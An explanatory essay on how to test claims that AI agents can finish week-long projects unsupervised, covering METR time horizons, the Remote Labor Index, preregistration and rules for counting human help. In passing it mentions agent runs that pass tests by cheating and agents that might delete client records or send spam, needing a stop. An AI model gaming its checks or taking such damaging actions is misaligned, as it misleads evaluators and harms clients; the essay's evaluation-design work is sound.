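# What would count as a credible demonstration that AI agents can complete week-long projects unsupervised

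## What the claim says and how long a week-long project is

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps to reach a goal. By itself, a model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the scaffold, runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the results, and stores notes and standing instructions. Any test of an agent therefore tests the model and scaffold together.

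METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, reported in March 2025 that the best agents could not carry out substantive projects by themselves. Its article, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, forecast that agents would manage a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend of the past six years continued for another two to four. In late 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a whole app in the style of the chat service Slack, a claim that 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* repeats. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that by November 2026 Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, had estimated that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, or up to a full working week. People are therefore already claiming that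 agents can complete week-long projects unsupervised, but almost every word of that claim can be interpreted in ways that make it easier or harder to meet.

### The words of the claim

A week-long project is one that would take a skilled person about 40 working hours or more, however long the agent takes. The parts of the work must also depend on each other. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the group keeps its measurements, does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. By the same reasoning, a week of typing in invoices would not be a week-long project. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

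How long a project takes also depends on who does it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. At that ratio, a job that fills a contractor's week would take a maintainer about two hours to a day. The fairer comparison for an agent is a skilled person who is new to the project and has the same brief (the initial instructions and files), since the agent also starts without background knowledge of the project. METR chose its human testers on that principle and compares them to a new hire or a freelancer.

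An open-ended project leaves choices of aim, method or quality to the worker, and no single automatic test can settle whether the result is good. In one eight-hour task in the study by Kwa and colleagues, the goal is to make an existing program for testing trading strategies thirty times faster while keeping all its functions. This is difficult, but a script can check the result. If a charity instead asks why its donors stop giving and what to do about it, the worker has to decide which records matter and when the analysis is good enough, and two of the charity's directors could disagree about the worth of the finished report. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that much office work is like this: goals shift, other people have to be consulted, and sometimes nobody is sure at the outset what needs doing.

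This word matters because success on tidy tasks does not automatically transfer to untidy ones. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as novelty or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks, even when the tasks took humans equally long. But models improved at a similar rate on both kinds, so messiness seems to lower their performance without stopping their progress. Even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, however.

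An agent works unsupervised if nobody changes what it does or delivers between the brief and the delivery. Any human action that does so is an intervention, including correcting an error, settling a question of taste or giving a stalled agent a hint. A checkpoint, where a person reviews unfinished work and approves or redirects it, is a planned intervention. Automatic reminders and tests inside the scaffold don't count as interventions, provided that nobody adjusts them during the attempt.

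Finally, "complete" should mean that the client accepts the work and pays for it without having it repaired. Passing a test is a weaker result. METR notes that agents' performance drops substantially when it scores their work as a whole instead of with an algorithm.

### Human time, running time and calendar time

Reports of long-running agents easily confuse human time with running time, which is how long the agent works, and calendar time, which is how long the client waits from brief to delivery, including any days when no work is done.

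An agent's running time, the time a person would need for the same work, and calendar time can differ enormously. An agent that watches sensor readings for a week and then writes a two-page summary has run for seven days, but a technician who checked the readings now and then might have spent two hours on the job. Another agent might take an hour to convert a large body of old code to a newer programming language, which would take a programmer forty hours. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent built and submitted a simple iPhone app in about 45 minutes, and Apple's decision came ten days later.

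Anthropic's 30-hour figure is how long the agent ran. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so 30 hours of steady progress could amount to far more than a week of human work. If the agent spent most of that time on dead ends, it could amount to an afternoon's work. Distinguishing these cases requires an estimate of how long a competent developer would have needed to build the same app. METR gives the same warning about its own measurements, which readers often mistake for how long an agent can keep going.

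### Once, more often than not, dependably

"Can" is as ambiguous as "week-long". The claim that agents can complete such projects may mean that an agent has done it at least once, that agents do it more often than not, or that they do it as reliably as a professional the client could hire instead. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next.

A single attempt is enough to show that an agent has once completed a week-long project unsupervised, if the record makes clear what the brief contained, what people did during the run and what came out. Benchmarks, the standard sets of automatically marked tasks, measure average performance and need to be cheap enough to run hundreds of times, which rules out attempts that cost thousands of dollars. Kapoor and colleagues argue that single successes still deserve attention, because what an agent can do today only with a generous budget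 and favourable conditions may soon be common, and firms and governments that hear of it early have time to prepare. They told Apple about their own result four weeks before publishing it, so that the company could get ready for automated submissions in bulk.

Kapoor and colleagues also say that when the underlying chance of success is low, one success proves that the task is feasible but is little evidence of how the next attempt will go. An agent that succeeds one time in twenty has a 64% chance of at least one success in twenty independent attempts, so a developer could truthfully publish one success without mentioning the other attempts. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend that experimenters report, where they can, a success rate over many attempts or per dollar spent alongside the best case.

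Showing that agents succeed more often than not requires an acceptance rate above one half, calculated as the number of accepted attempts divided by all attempts started. How the successes are distributed across tasks also matters. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A client with one project needs to know which group it belongs to and can't determine that from the average.

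An agent's dependability should be compared with that of people, who also fail. In the study by Kwa and colleagues, human testers succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts (51%) at the longer tasks. These testers were skilled, with about five years of experience on average, but they were working fast on unfamiliar test problems. A professional with a paying client and a reputation to keep would presumably do better. A trial can therefore find the right bar only by having professionals do comparable projects under the same rules, not by requiring 100% or adopting the testers' success rate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, writes that a graph based on 50% success does not address reliable performance at all (Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*).

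### How METR computes a time horizon

The graph he had in mind shows the 50% time horizon, the best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can handle. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first measures how long each task takes people. Skilled testers attempt the task with the same instructions as the agent, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful testers' times, which gives less weight to one very slow worker than the ordinary average does. If three testers finish in 2, 4 and 8 hours and a fourth gives up, the human time is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or 4 hours.

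Then the agent attempts each task several times, eight in the original study and six in METR's later practice. METR counts each run as a success or a failure. If a task is scored on a scale, a run succeeds when it reaches a threshold that represents human performance. METR also looks for runs that passed by cheating, because counting them as successes makes the horizon longer.

The last step fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time of a task, the model for the agent's chance of success *p* is

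$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting sets *h* and β so that the curve lies as close as possible to the agent's record. When a task's human time equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of human time counts as an equal step in difficulty.

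Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of runs on 4-hour tasks, 50% on 16-hour tasks and 20% on 64-hour tasks. With natural logarithms, *h* = 16 hours and β = 1 fit these results exactly, and the formula simplifies to *p* = *h* / (*h* + *t*). The agent's predicted chance of finishing a 40-hour week's work is then 16/56, or about 29%.

On the same slope, an agent needs a 50% horizon of 40 hours to complete half of week-long tasks, 160 hours to complete 80% of them, and 760 hours to complete 95%. Kwa and colleagues count 167 working hours to a month, so the last two horizons are roughly one month and four and a half months. The slope is plausible, since they found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and β = 1 corresponds to a factor of four. A reported one-week horizon would therefore support the claim that an agent succeeds about half the time on week-long tasks like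 METR's, but would fall far short of supporting the claim about professionals.

### Why the time horizon cannot settle the question

METR's time horizon values have risen steeply. The first three rows below come from METR (2026), which introduced Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged set of 228 tasks, in January 2026. These rows are slightly out of date because METR corrected an error in the fitting that March.

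| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 hours | | Marcus |

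The intervals widen because METR needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks that it passes to locate the point where it succeeds half the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. An interval of 5 to 66 hours includes both a morning's work and a week and a half of work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, the last model it measured on that set, with a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

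A working week is well beyond that line. The tasks in the original study were at most 30 hours long, so none was as long as a week. The enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. An estimate like Todd's 30 to 40 hours therefore cannot be based on many examples of agents doing jobs that long. Todd's figure comes from converting a score on Anthropic's internal capability index into hours.

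Such conversions assume that difficulty rises with human time in the same way at every task length, which is known to be false over one range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a flexible curve and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI models than two-minute tasks. Elsewhere the relation was close to the straight line that METR assumes. That is reassuring for horizons of a few hours, but a curve fitted to shorter tasks cannot show whether the relation holds at forty hours.

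The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the figures to allow for differences between testers. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical, by as much as individual testers differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a value of 16 hours could mean anything from 7 to 37 hours. The growth rate hardly changed in the same analysis, which makes the trend much more certain than any single point on it.

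Adding more long tasks would fix some of this, but the tasks still wouldn't be open-ended. Figures from inside AI companies suggest that models do much worse on open-ended work than on benchmarks. Naam compares what OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. On real internal work, models reached 80% success at tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his correction for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because task length is measured by how long a person takes, and a specialist in the field can be much quicker than METR's testers. Naam estimates that this accounts for up to a tenfold difference, which would still leave a factor of three or four to explain. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees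 than on METR's original ones, though researchers disagree about how to interpret this.

METR has since changed its tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reports its newest measurements. The update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially on tasks whose answers a program can check, but models lag on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI models, its staff found none of the designs useful. Recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were nonetheless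 rated "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models from a year earlier were rated "clearly below the bar". This suggests that the bar is below the standard of work METR's own researchers would use. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects that trends on such hard-to-check work will remain difficult to establish.

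## Drawing the projects and registering the plan in advance

The share of week-long projects that agents complete in a test depends heavily on who picks the projects. A developer who privately tries an agent on a hundred projects and publishes only the ten that went well can report complete success. A critic who knows what the agent does badly can build a test that it always fails. A trial guards against both by drawing the projects at random from a defined body of work and publishing the plan before the first attempt.

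### From a body of work to a sample

The experimenters first define the population, which is all the work the claim covers. An example is "freelance design projects of 40 hours or more that a client paid for in 2025." "Knowledge work" is too vague, because nobody could list what belongs to it. The experimenters then list every eligible project they can reach and choose among them at random.

Experimenters who want enough projects of each kind can divide the list by trade and draw a set number from each part, which statisticians call stratified sampling. *EvalResearchBench* (2026), a study of whether agents can design tests of other AI models, used this method on a small scale. Its baseline is a random draw of 40 tasks each in coding, "co-work" and reasoning, made without looking at how the models under test had scored. The draw used a seed, a number that starts a random-number generator,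 so anyone with the seed and the list can repeat it. Experimenters could still try different seeds until one gave a convenient sample. To rule this out, they can deposit the list first and take the seed from a later public lottery.

The projects should be jobs that somebody actually ordered. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of paid work in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI. Experts invented the tasks for two of them, OpenAI's GDPval and Mercor's APEX-Agents. Mercor also used language models to make its tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how far this moved the tasks away from ordinary work. GDPval's tasks take people seven hours on average and APEX-Agents' tasks take two, so both benchmarks provide little evidence about week-long projects.

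Projects could also be drawn from an organisation's own workload. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the marking scheme. This result covers only Epoch's work, and it is not an acceptance rate, because models could get the same average if every piece of work were about two-thirds right and a client would have accepted none of it.

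For each project drawn, the people who did the work should confirm how long it took and what the client paid, preferably from time sheets and invoices. Otherwise the trial will have the same weakness as METR's longest tasks, most of which have only estimated times.

Experimenters must also keep the briefs and the finished work out of the agent's reach. AI models learn from enormous amounts of web text, and a designer's old project may be in an online portfolio. Experimenters can keep the projects private, block the websites that show them, or use work finished after the model's training data ends. None of these methods is completely reliable. Brand and Burnham note that archives and other sites may hold copies of a blocked page. A private brief reaches the developer's servers as soon as the agent reads it, so the experimenters need a contract that forbids the developer from training on it.

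An agent that can search the web may also find information that wasn't available when an old brief was written. About 5% of GDPval's tasks are set at a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier to write once the half-year is over.

### How the Remote Labor Index drew its projects

The Remote Labor Index is the closest existing thing to such a sample. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, and the data company Scale AI launched it in October 2025. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and kept the 43 that suited a standardised test. They posted a job in each category and hired 358 experienced freelancers, who sold them samples of past work for an average of $41 each. The team reviewed and cleaned the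 resulting 550 projects. The final index has 240 projects in 23 categories, including about 40 that the team commissioned or found outside the Upwork categories. Each project has a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work.

One project is a set of five short 3D animations to show off a new pair of earbuds. Others include interior designs for an apartment, a browser game and an interactive map of national happiness scores. Most of the work is visual or audio, because evaluators had to be able to inspect it in a web browser.

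This is a much better basis for a general claim than demonstrations chosen by a developer, but it is not a random sample of freelance work. The freelancers decided which projects to sell, and they presumably offered tidy ones that had gone well and whose files they still had. Asking each freelancer for a list of all recent jobs and drawing from that list would have removed this choice.

The exclusions matter more. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires contact with the client, teamwork, or a wait before anyone can judge the result, as improving a website's search ranking does. They also made sure every brief contained all the information needed. A real client may forget to mention something important or change their mind partway through, and handling that is part of what makes a week-long project difficult. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even high scores would mean that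 people delegate more tasks to AI, but not that AI automates whole jobs.

Another exclusion makes the index harder for agents. Mazeika and colleagues dropped content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, and including them would have provided little information. That makes sense for a benchmark meant to track progress, but a sample without the work agents do best will underestimate the share of remote work they can do.

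The team also kept only projects that the professional had completed successfully. The human success rate in the index is therefore 100% by design, and a trial comparing agents with professionals who sometimes fail has to measure those failures separately.

### How many of its projects are week-long

The freelancers' self-reported working hours are available for 84% of the projects, with a mean of 28.9, a median of 11.5 and a maximum of 450. The average is close to that of 275 jobs by a random sample of Upwork freelancers. Longer projects also tended to have higher prices, with a correlation of 0.785 on logarithmic scales, which Brand and Burnham take as a sign that the times are fairly realistic. But the same person usually supplied both numbers, so this is weaker evidence than an invoice would be.

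Mazeika and colleagues do not say how many projects took more than 40 hours, but their figures allow an estimate. The times roughly follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. The ratio of the mean to the median gives the width *s* of that curve:

$$s = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{28.9}{11.5}} \approx 1.36, \qquad \frac{\ln(40/11.5)}{s} \approx 0.92$$

The typical project in the index takes a day and a half. Forty hours is about 0.92 standard deviations above the median, and 18% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so about 36 of the roughly 200 timed projects would be week-long.

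### How many projects agents completed

For each project, three evaluators compared the agent's work with the professional's. The agent succeeded if a majority judged its work at least as good and thought a reasonable client would accept it. The index's automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent succeeded. This is effectively an acceptance rate, with trained evaluators standing in for the client.

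The table gives selected scores from the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, with the number of projects that each percentage implies.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, the best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

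The leaderboard has no scores for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Scale Labs says the scores come from 230 private projects, and the other ten are public examples. But 6.25% and 8.33% are 15 and 20 projects out of 240, and neither is a whole number of projects out of 230, so the scores seem to include the public ten.

The best score rose more than sixfold in less than a year, but the test setup changed as well as the models. At launch, agents that operated a desktop computer had one hour per project by default. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in mid-2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a larger budget. A second agent criticised each draft, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The Center reasonably made these changes so that a poor setup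 would not hide what the models could do. But because the setup changed, the published scores cannot show how much of the rise came from better models.

Even the best result is far below half. It shows that an agent can sometimes match a professional on commissioned work without help, but neither organisation says how many of Fable 5's 38 successes were on projects of more than 40 hours. If the agent succeeded equally often on projects of all lengths, the number would be about seven.

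### Long projects were not harder

When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by human time, the success rates of the newer models were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The agents could not do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music or testing a fast-moving game, but they took only minutes on other work that takes a person hours, such as coding or digital art. The Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons do not suit this kind of work. Flat success rates make the slope β in the time horizon formula almost zero, so the curve does not cross 50% at any meaningful length and there is no horizon to report.

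Length may still affect success. Thirty-eight successes spread over several groups leave only a few in each, and any trend would be harder to see if freelancers misremembered their hours. The mix of work may also change with length. Suppose an agent completes 30% of short coding projects and 20% of long ones, and 5% of short music projects and no long ones. It would complete 10 of 100 short projects if 20 were coding and 80 were music, and 16 of 100 long projects if 80 were coding and 20 were music. Its overall success would rise with length even though longer projects are harder in both fields. The Center itself accepts that human time predicts difficulty well within some fields, including coding.

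Either way, success on 40-hour projects of one kind does not show that an agent can do other kinds of work. An agent that can animate the earbuds, which took a freelancer 60 hours, may still fail at a three-hour transcription. A trial should keep the 40-hour minimum because the claim is about week-long projects, but it should also name the kinds of work it covers, draw enough projects of each kind, and report the results for each kind separately. Adding some shorter projects of the same kinds would show whether length itself causes failures.

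The kind of work in a project matters as well as its length. Brand and Burnham got the impression from the public examples that the projects in the index take people so long because they involve many fiddly details. An agent that gets through such details quickly has saved its client a week of work, but it may never have had to build on a difficult early decision. To check that a project tests this too, the experimenters can ask the professionals who did it whether its later parts depended on earlier choices.

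### Work that takes weeks of calendar time

Some jobs take weeks because the worker has to wait for things to happen. The Remote Labor Index includes no jobs whose results can be judged only after a wait, but *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on work that involves waiting. Its eight tasks include sending a daily news digest, watching prices, and warning of news before a prediction market reacts to it. The agent works in a replay of several weeks of real news, market data and social-media posts. A simulated clock jumps forward whenever the agent chooses to wait, so a run does not take weeks. All the data date from after 1 March 2026, later than the known training data of the models tested.

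The agents sometimes failed in ways that a short test would miss. One, running on a small Claude model, delivered its digest properly for a week, was inactive for three weeks, and then tried to send all the missing issues on the last day. Other agents settled on a bad routine at the start and kept to it. In a task of spotting popular posts, a run that checked every 12 hours scored 5.5 out of 100, while runs of the same model that checked every six hours scored 38. On every task, scores varied more between repeated runs of the same model and setup than between different models or setups. Jin and colleagues left out stronger models that would have cost too much to run, so the failure rates may not apply to the best agents.

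Tasks that consist mostly of waiting take little human time, so success at them would not show that an agent can complete a week-long project. But an agent that forgets its instructions after a week cannot take over a project in which the client's data arrive in stages. If the population includes projects with long waits, the experimenters should record calendar time as well as human time and treat those projects as a separate group. Replaying recorded events makes these projects practical to test, but the events do not respond to what the agent does, so its emails, for example, will go unanswered.

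### What the plan must fix

Once the experimenters have a rule for drawing projects, they should preregister the trial, which means depositing the complete plan with a public, time-stamped registry before the first attempt. If the briefs have to stay secret, the experimenters can instead publish a hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents. Any later change to the file would produce a different code. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reports on AI evaluations, calls for a public plan of this kind that includes the criteria for selecting and excluding tasks.

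Psychologists adopted preregistration after discovering how unreliable their literature was. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites a large project that repeated published experiments and found statistically significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the original studies. One cause was that researchers made many small choices after seeing their data. Vaccaro argues that experiments with AI agents are even more vulnerable, because trying another prompt or model often costs only pennies and leaves no trace in the published paper.

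She demonstrated this by testing whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an estimate drift towards a number mentioned earlier. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model, the wording, the treatment of outliers and other choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could have picked a few versions that agreed with each other and presented them as a robust finding.

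For a trial of week-long projects, the plan should fix at least the following.

| Item in the plan | Abuse it prevents |
|---|---|
| The projects, or the list and the rule for drawing from it | Replacing projects that the agent failed |
| The exact versions of the model and scaffold, with all instructions | Trying many setups and reporting the best one |
| The budget and time limit for each attempt | Giving extra time or money to promising attempts |
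| The number of attempts | Stopping after a lucky streak |
| The definition of success and the choice of judges | Lowering the standard to suit the work delivered |
| The permitted exclusions | Dismissing failures as technical faults |
| The analysis | Picking out the subgroup or average that looks best |

The plan needs to include the agent's instructions word for word. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which an agent chooses a research question, carries out the study and writes the paper. In one development run, with the field set to computer science, none of the 15 questions the agent proposed concerned a societal problem. For the next run, Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, and 14 of the 15 questions concerned one. Other instructions also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect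 of that sentence, but it suggests that one sentence in the instructions can substantially change what an agent does.

In the template, Vaccaro also asks researchers to report their pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried. A trial of this size would be reckless without pilots, but the pilot projects should not reappear in the trial, since the experimenters may have adjusted the scaffold until it could do those particular projects.

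Week-long attempts are too expensive for anyone to try thousands of versions. The greater risk is that experimenters with perhaps 30 such attempts will look for a reason to excuse every failure.

### Counting every attempt

The acceptance rate counts every attempt started, including those the agent doesn't finish. For the same reason, clinical researchers who follow the intention-to-treat principle count all patients in their assigned groups, even those who stop taking the drug. Otherwise a drug that makes the sickest patients drop out would seem to work better than it does. Suppose an agent starts 30 projects, crashes or gives up on 12, and delivers 18, of which clients accept 12. Counting only deliveries gives a rate of 67%, but a client who hands the agent a project has a 40% chance of getting acceptable work.

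Readers can check such a rate only if they know how many attempts it was calculated from. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports a score of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index, while the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs report 15.8%. No whole number of projects out of 240 comes to 16.1%, so that score was probably calculated from a different number of projects. This gap is small, but leaving out attempts can badly distort a result if an agent tends to break down on the hardest work.

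Some interruptions, such as a power cut at the data centre, aren't the agent's fault. The plan can allow restarts after these if it lists the acceptable causes, limits the number of restarts and requires a record of each one. A crash in the scaffold should count as a failure, because the trial tests the model and scaffold together.

### Holding sceptics to the same plan

Preregistration also stops critics from raising the standard after an agent has met it. Experimenters can ask a critic such as Marcus, who objects to the 50% standard, which projects and what acceptance rate would change his mind, and include his signed answer in the plan. The critic can also inspect the briefs in confidence and watch the draw.

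If the agent then reaches the agreed rate, the critic may still say that other kinds of work are harder. That may well be true, but it is a new claim that needs its own trial. Likewise, the developer cannot declare the projects unfair after a bad result.

### Preregistered evaluations so far

Few evaluations of AI agents have been preregistered, and apparently none of those tested week-long projects for clients. Two studies from October 2026 show that preregistration is practical. *SlowLab* (2026) tests agents on a simulated year of irreversible experiments. The researchers fixed the sample size, models, prompts and statistical tests in advance, and the software would not start unless all 167 locked files matched their hashes. All 480 planned simulations finished. In a second part of the study, seven attempts stopped when the connection to the model dropped, and the researchers resumed them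 from the same point. One attempt needed more than the two retries the plan allowed because the researchers' software had a fault, and they recorded their decision to permit the extra retries.

Fujimura's study is closer to open-ended work, since the agent had to choose its own question. After 13 development runs and a pilot, Fujimura froze the system, registered four more runs and reported all of them. Each produced a finished paper with no research advice from a person. Each run was limited to 12 hours for the draft and two hours for revisions, and only AI reviewers judged the quality, so the study does not show that the papers were worth a week of a researcher's time. Fujimura also counts the pilot as a fifth success, but decided this after three of the later results were known. The paper reports this as a departure from the plan, and without the pilot the count is four successes in four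 registered runs.

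## Running the agent without human help

A registered plan fixes what the agent will get, but people can still help it at every stage, often without meaning to. A good website delivered after a week without intervention proves little if a programmer first split the job into forty small steps, or if the experimenters sent the client the best of five versions the agent built. Help before the brief or after the delivery falls outside the attempt, so it is not strictly an intervention, but it can replace just as much of the worker's effort. A trial therefore needs one rule that covers help before, during and after the attempt.

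### A working rule

A human action counts as help if it supplies information, a decision or work that a professional hired with the same brief would have had to supply. In a website design project, working out what visitors are looking for is help, because a client would be paying the designer to do that, but sending the client's logo is not, because any designer would get it from the client.

Before the run, help is easiest to hide in the brief. Experimenters can fairly use a brief of any length that the client wrote for a human, but if they add a list of steps, they have done some of the agent's planning. They can also share the client's existing tests, as long as agents and professionals both get them. But anyone who writes new tests for the trial is deciding what the product must do, which is often the hardest part of an open-ended project.

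Tuning the scaffold is harder to judge, because every scaffold contains human advice. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, drew a sensible line. They gave agents six days to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' own authors then judged the results. The team gave no guidance specific to either question and changed the scaffold only in ways that would suit machine-learning research in general. For example, agents in pilot runs had settled on an approach too early, so the team told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second AI judged that they had explored enough. That advice would fit almost any research project. Telling the agent which data to explore would not have been acceptable. (The advice didn't work very well either. One agent settled on its method after five hours.)

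Even a very short message during the run can count as help. If an agent produces three designs and the operator replies "the second", the operator has made a decision that the agent was supposed to make. An operator who restarts an agent that keeps repeating the same steps has noticed that it was stuck, which the agent should have noticed itself. Finding a password that the agent has lost also counts as help.

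After the run, nobody may repair the work or choose between versions. The agent has to identify the files it is submitting. The experimenters may convert those files to a format the judges can open if they do it the same way for every attempt.

Kirgis and colleagues documented three interventions. They patched a fault in the scaffold, extended the deadline by 24 hours when the agents' own reviews were still "Weak Reject", and asked for a rewrite because the papers were unreadable. The extension and the rewrite were clearly help, since both responded to the quality of the work. This help barely weakens the conclusion, because the judges rejected both papers anyway, and an agent that fails with help would presumably have failed without it. If the judges had accepted the papers, the same help would have ruled out any claim that the agents had worked unsupervised.

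### Questions, logins, crashes and safety stops

Some human actions are difficult to classify, and the plan should rule on them before the first attempt.

A freelancer designing a café's menu might ask whether the café still serves breakfast, so a trial in which nobody may answer the agent's questions demands more of it than of a professional. But if the client may answer anything, the agent can ask the client to review its draft. The experimenters can avoid both problems by preparing answers in advance. Several professionals read the brief and list the questions they would ask, and the client writes answers to the factual ones. When the agent asks for one of these facts, a clerk sends the prepared answer and the attempt continues, because the answers are part of the brief that workers get on request. The clerk replies to every other question with "please use your own judgment". If the agent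 needs an essential fact that nobody foresaw, the client can make it available to everyone working on that project, and the experimenters should report the acceptance rate with and without the affected attempts.

Some websites require a person to confirm a login with a code sent to a phone (two-factor authentication) or to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. The operator should complete as many of these steps as possible in advance. If one comes up later, the operator may complete it when the agent asks, and the attempt continues, because these steps check whether the worker is human, not whether the work is good. The attempt fails if the operator adds a hint, such as "you're on the wrong page". It also fails if the agent waits silently at the login screen until its time runs out, since a professional would have phoned the client. The plan should cap the number of these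 steps, because a client who has to be available twenty times a day can't leave the agent alone.

If a server crashes, the attempt may continue only if the cause is on the plan's list of acceptable causes. A scaffold crash isn't on that list, so it ends the attempt unless the scaffold recovers by itself. After an allowed crash, the attempt should continue from the last saved state, because starting again would give the agent a second chance at a project that may have been going badly. If the saved state is lost, the agent can restart once from the original brief. The person who decides this should see only the error report, not the work.

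Outages are common enough in long runs to affect results. In *EdgeBench*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran agents for 12 hours at a time and found that GPT-5.4's service failed far more often than GPT-5.5's, especially after the sixth hour. They argue that outages should count in the measurement, because an agent doing real work would face them too. A trial would have to count every run, but their scores include only the runs they considered valid, so for some tasks GPT-5.4's score comes from fewer than the planned three runs.

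Finally, somebody may have to stop an agent that is about to delete a client's records or send spam. That attempt counts as a failure, because the client would otherwise have suffered the damage or had to prevent it. The operator can't correct the agent and let it continue, because the correction would be an especially valuable hint. If an independent reviewer finds that the action was harmless and within the brief, the attempt resumes from the saved state, and nobody tells the agent why it was stopped. The person who can stop a run shouldn't be someone who wants the agent to succeed, because they might hesitate for fear of spoiling the result.

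### The App Store experiment

Kapoor and colleagues recorded every intervention in their App Store experiment and explained how they classified each one, so these rules can be applied to a real run. They were testing whether an agent could handle the bureaucracy of publishing software, so the app could be simple. The agent had to get the certificates that identify an app's maker, prepare the store listing and its screenshots, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's questionnaires, submit the app and deal with any objections. The attempt would succeed if the app appeared in the App Store.

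The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It controlled a virtual Mac and had accounts with Apple, Gmail and the code-hosting site GitHub. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work. The team then did two dry runs of the same task, without submitting anything to Apple, and fixed the faults they found.

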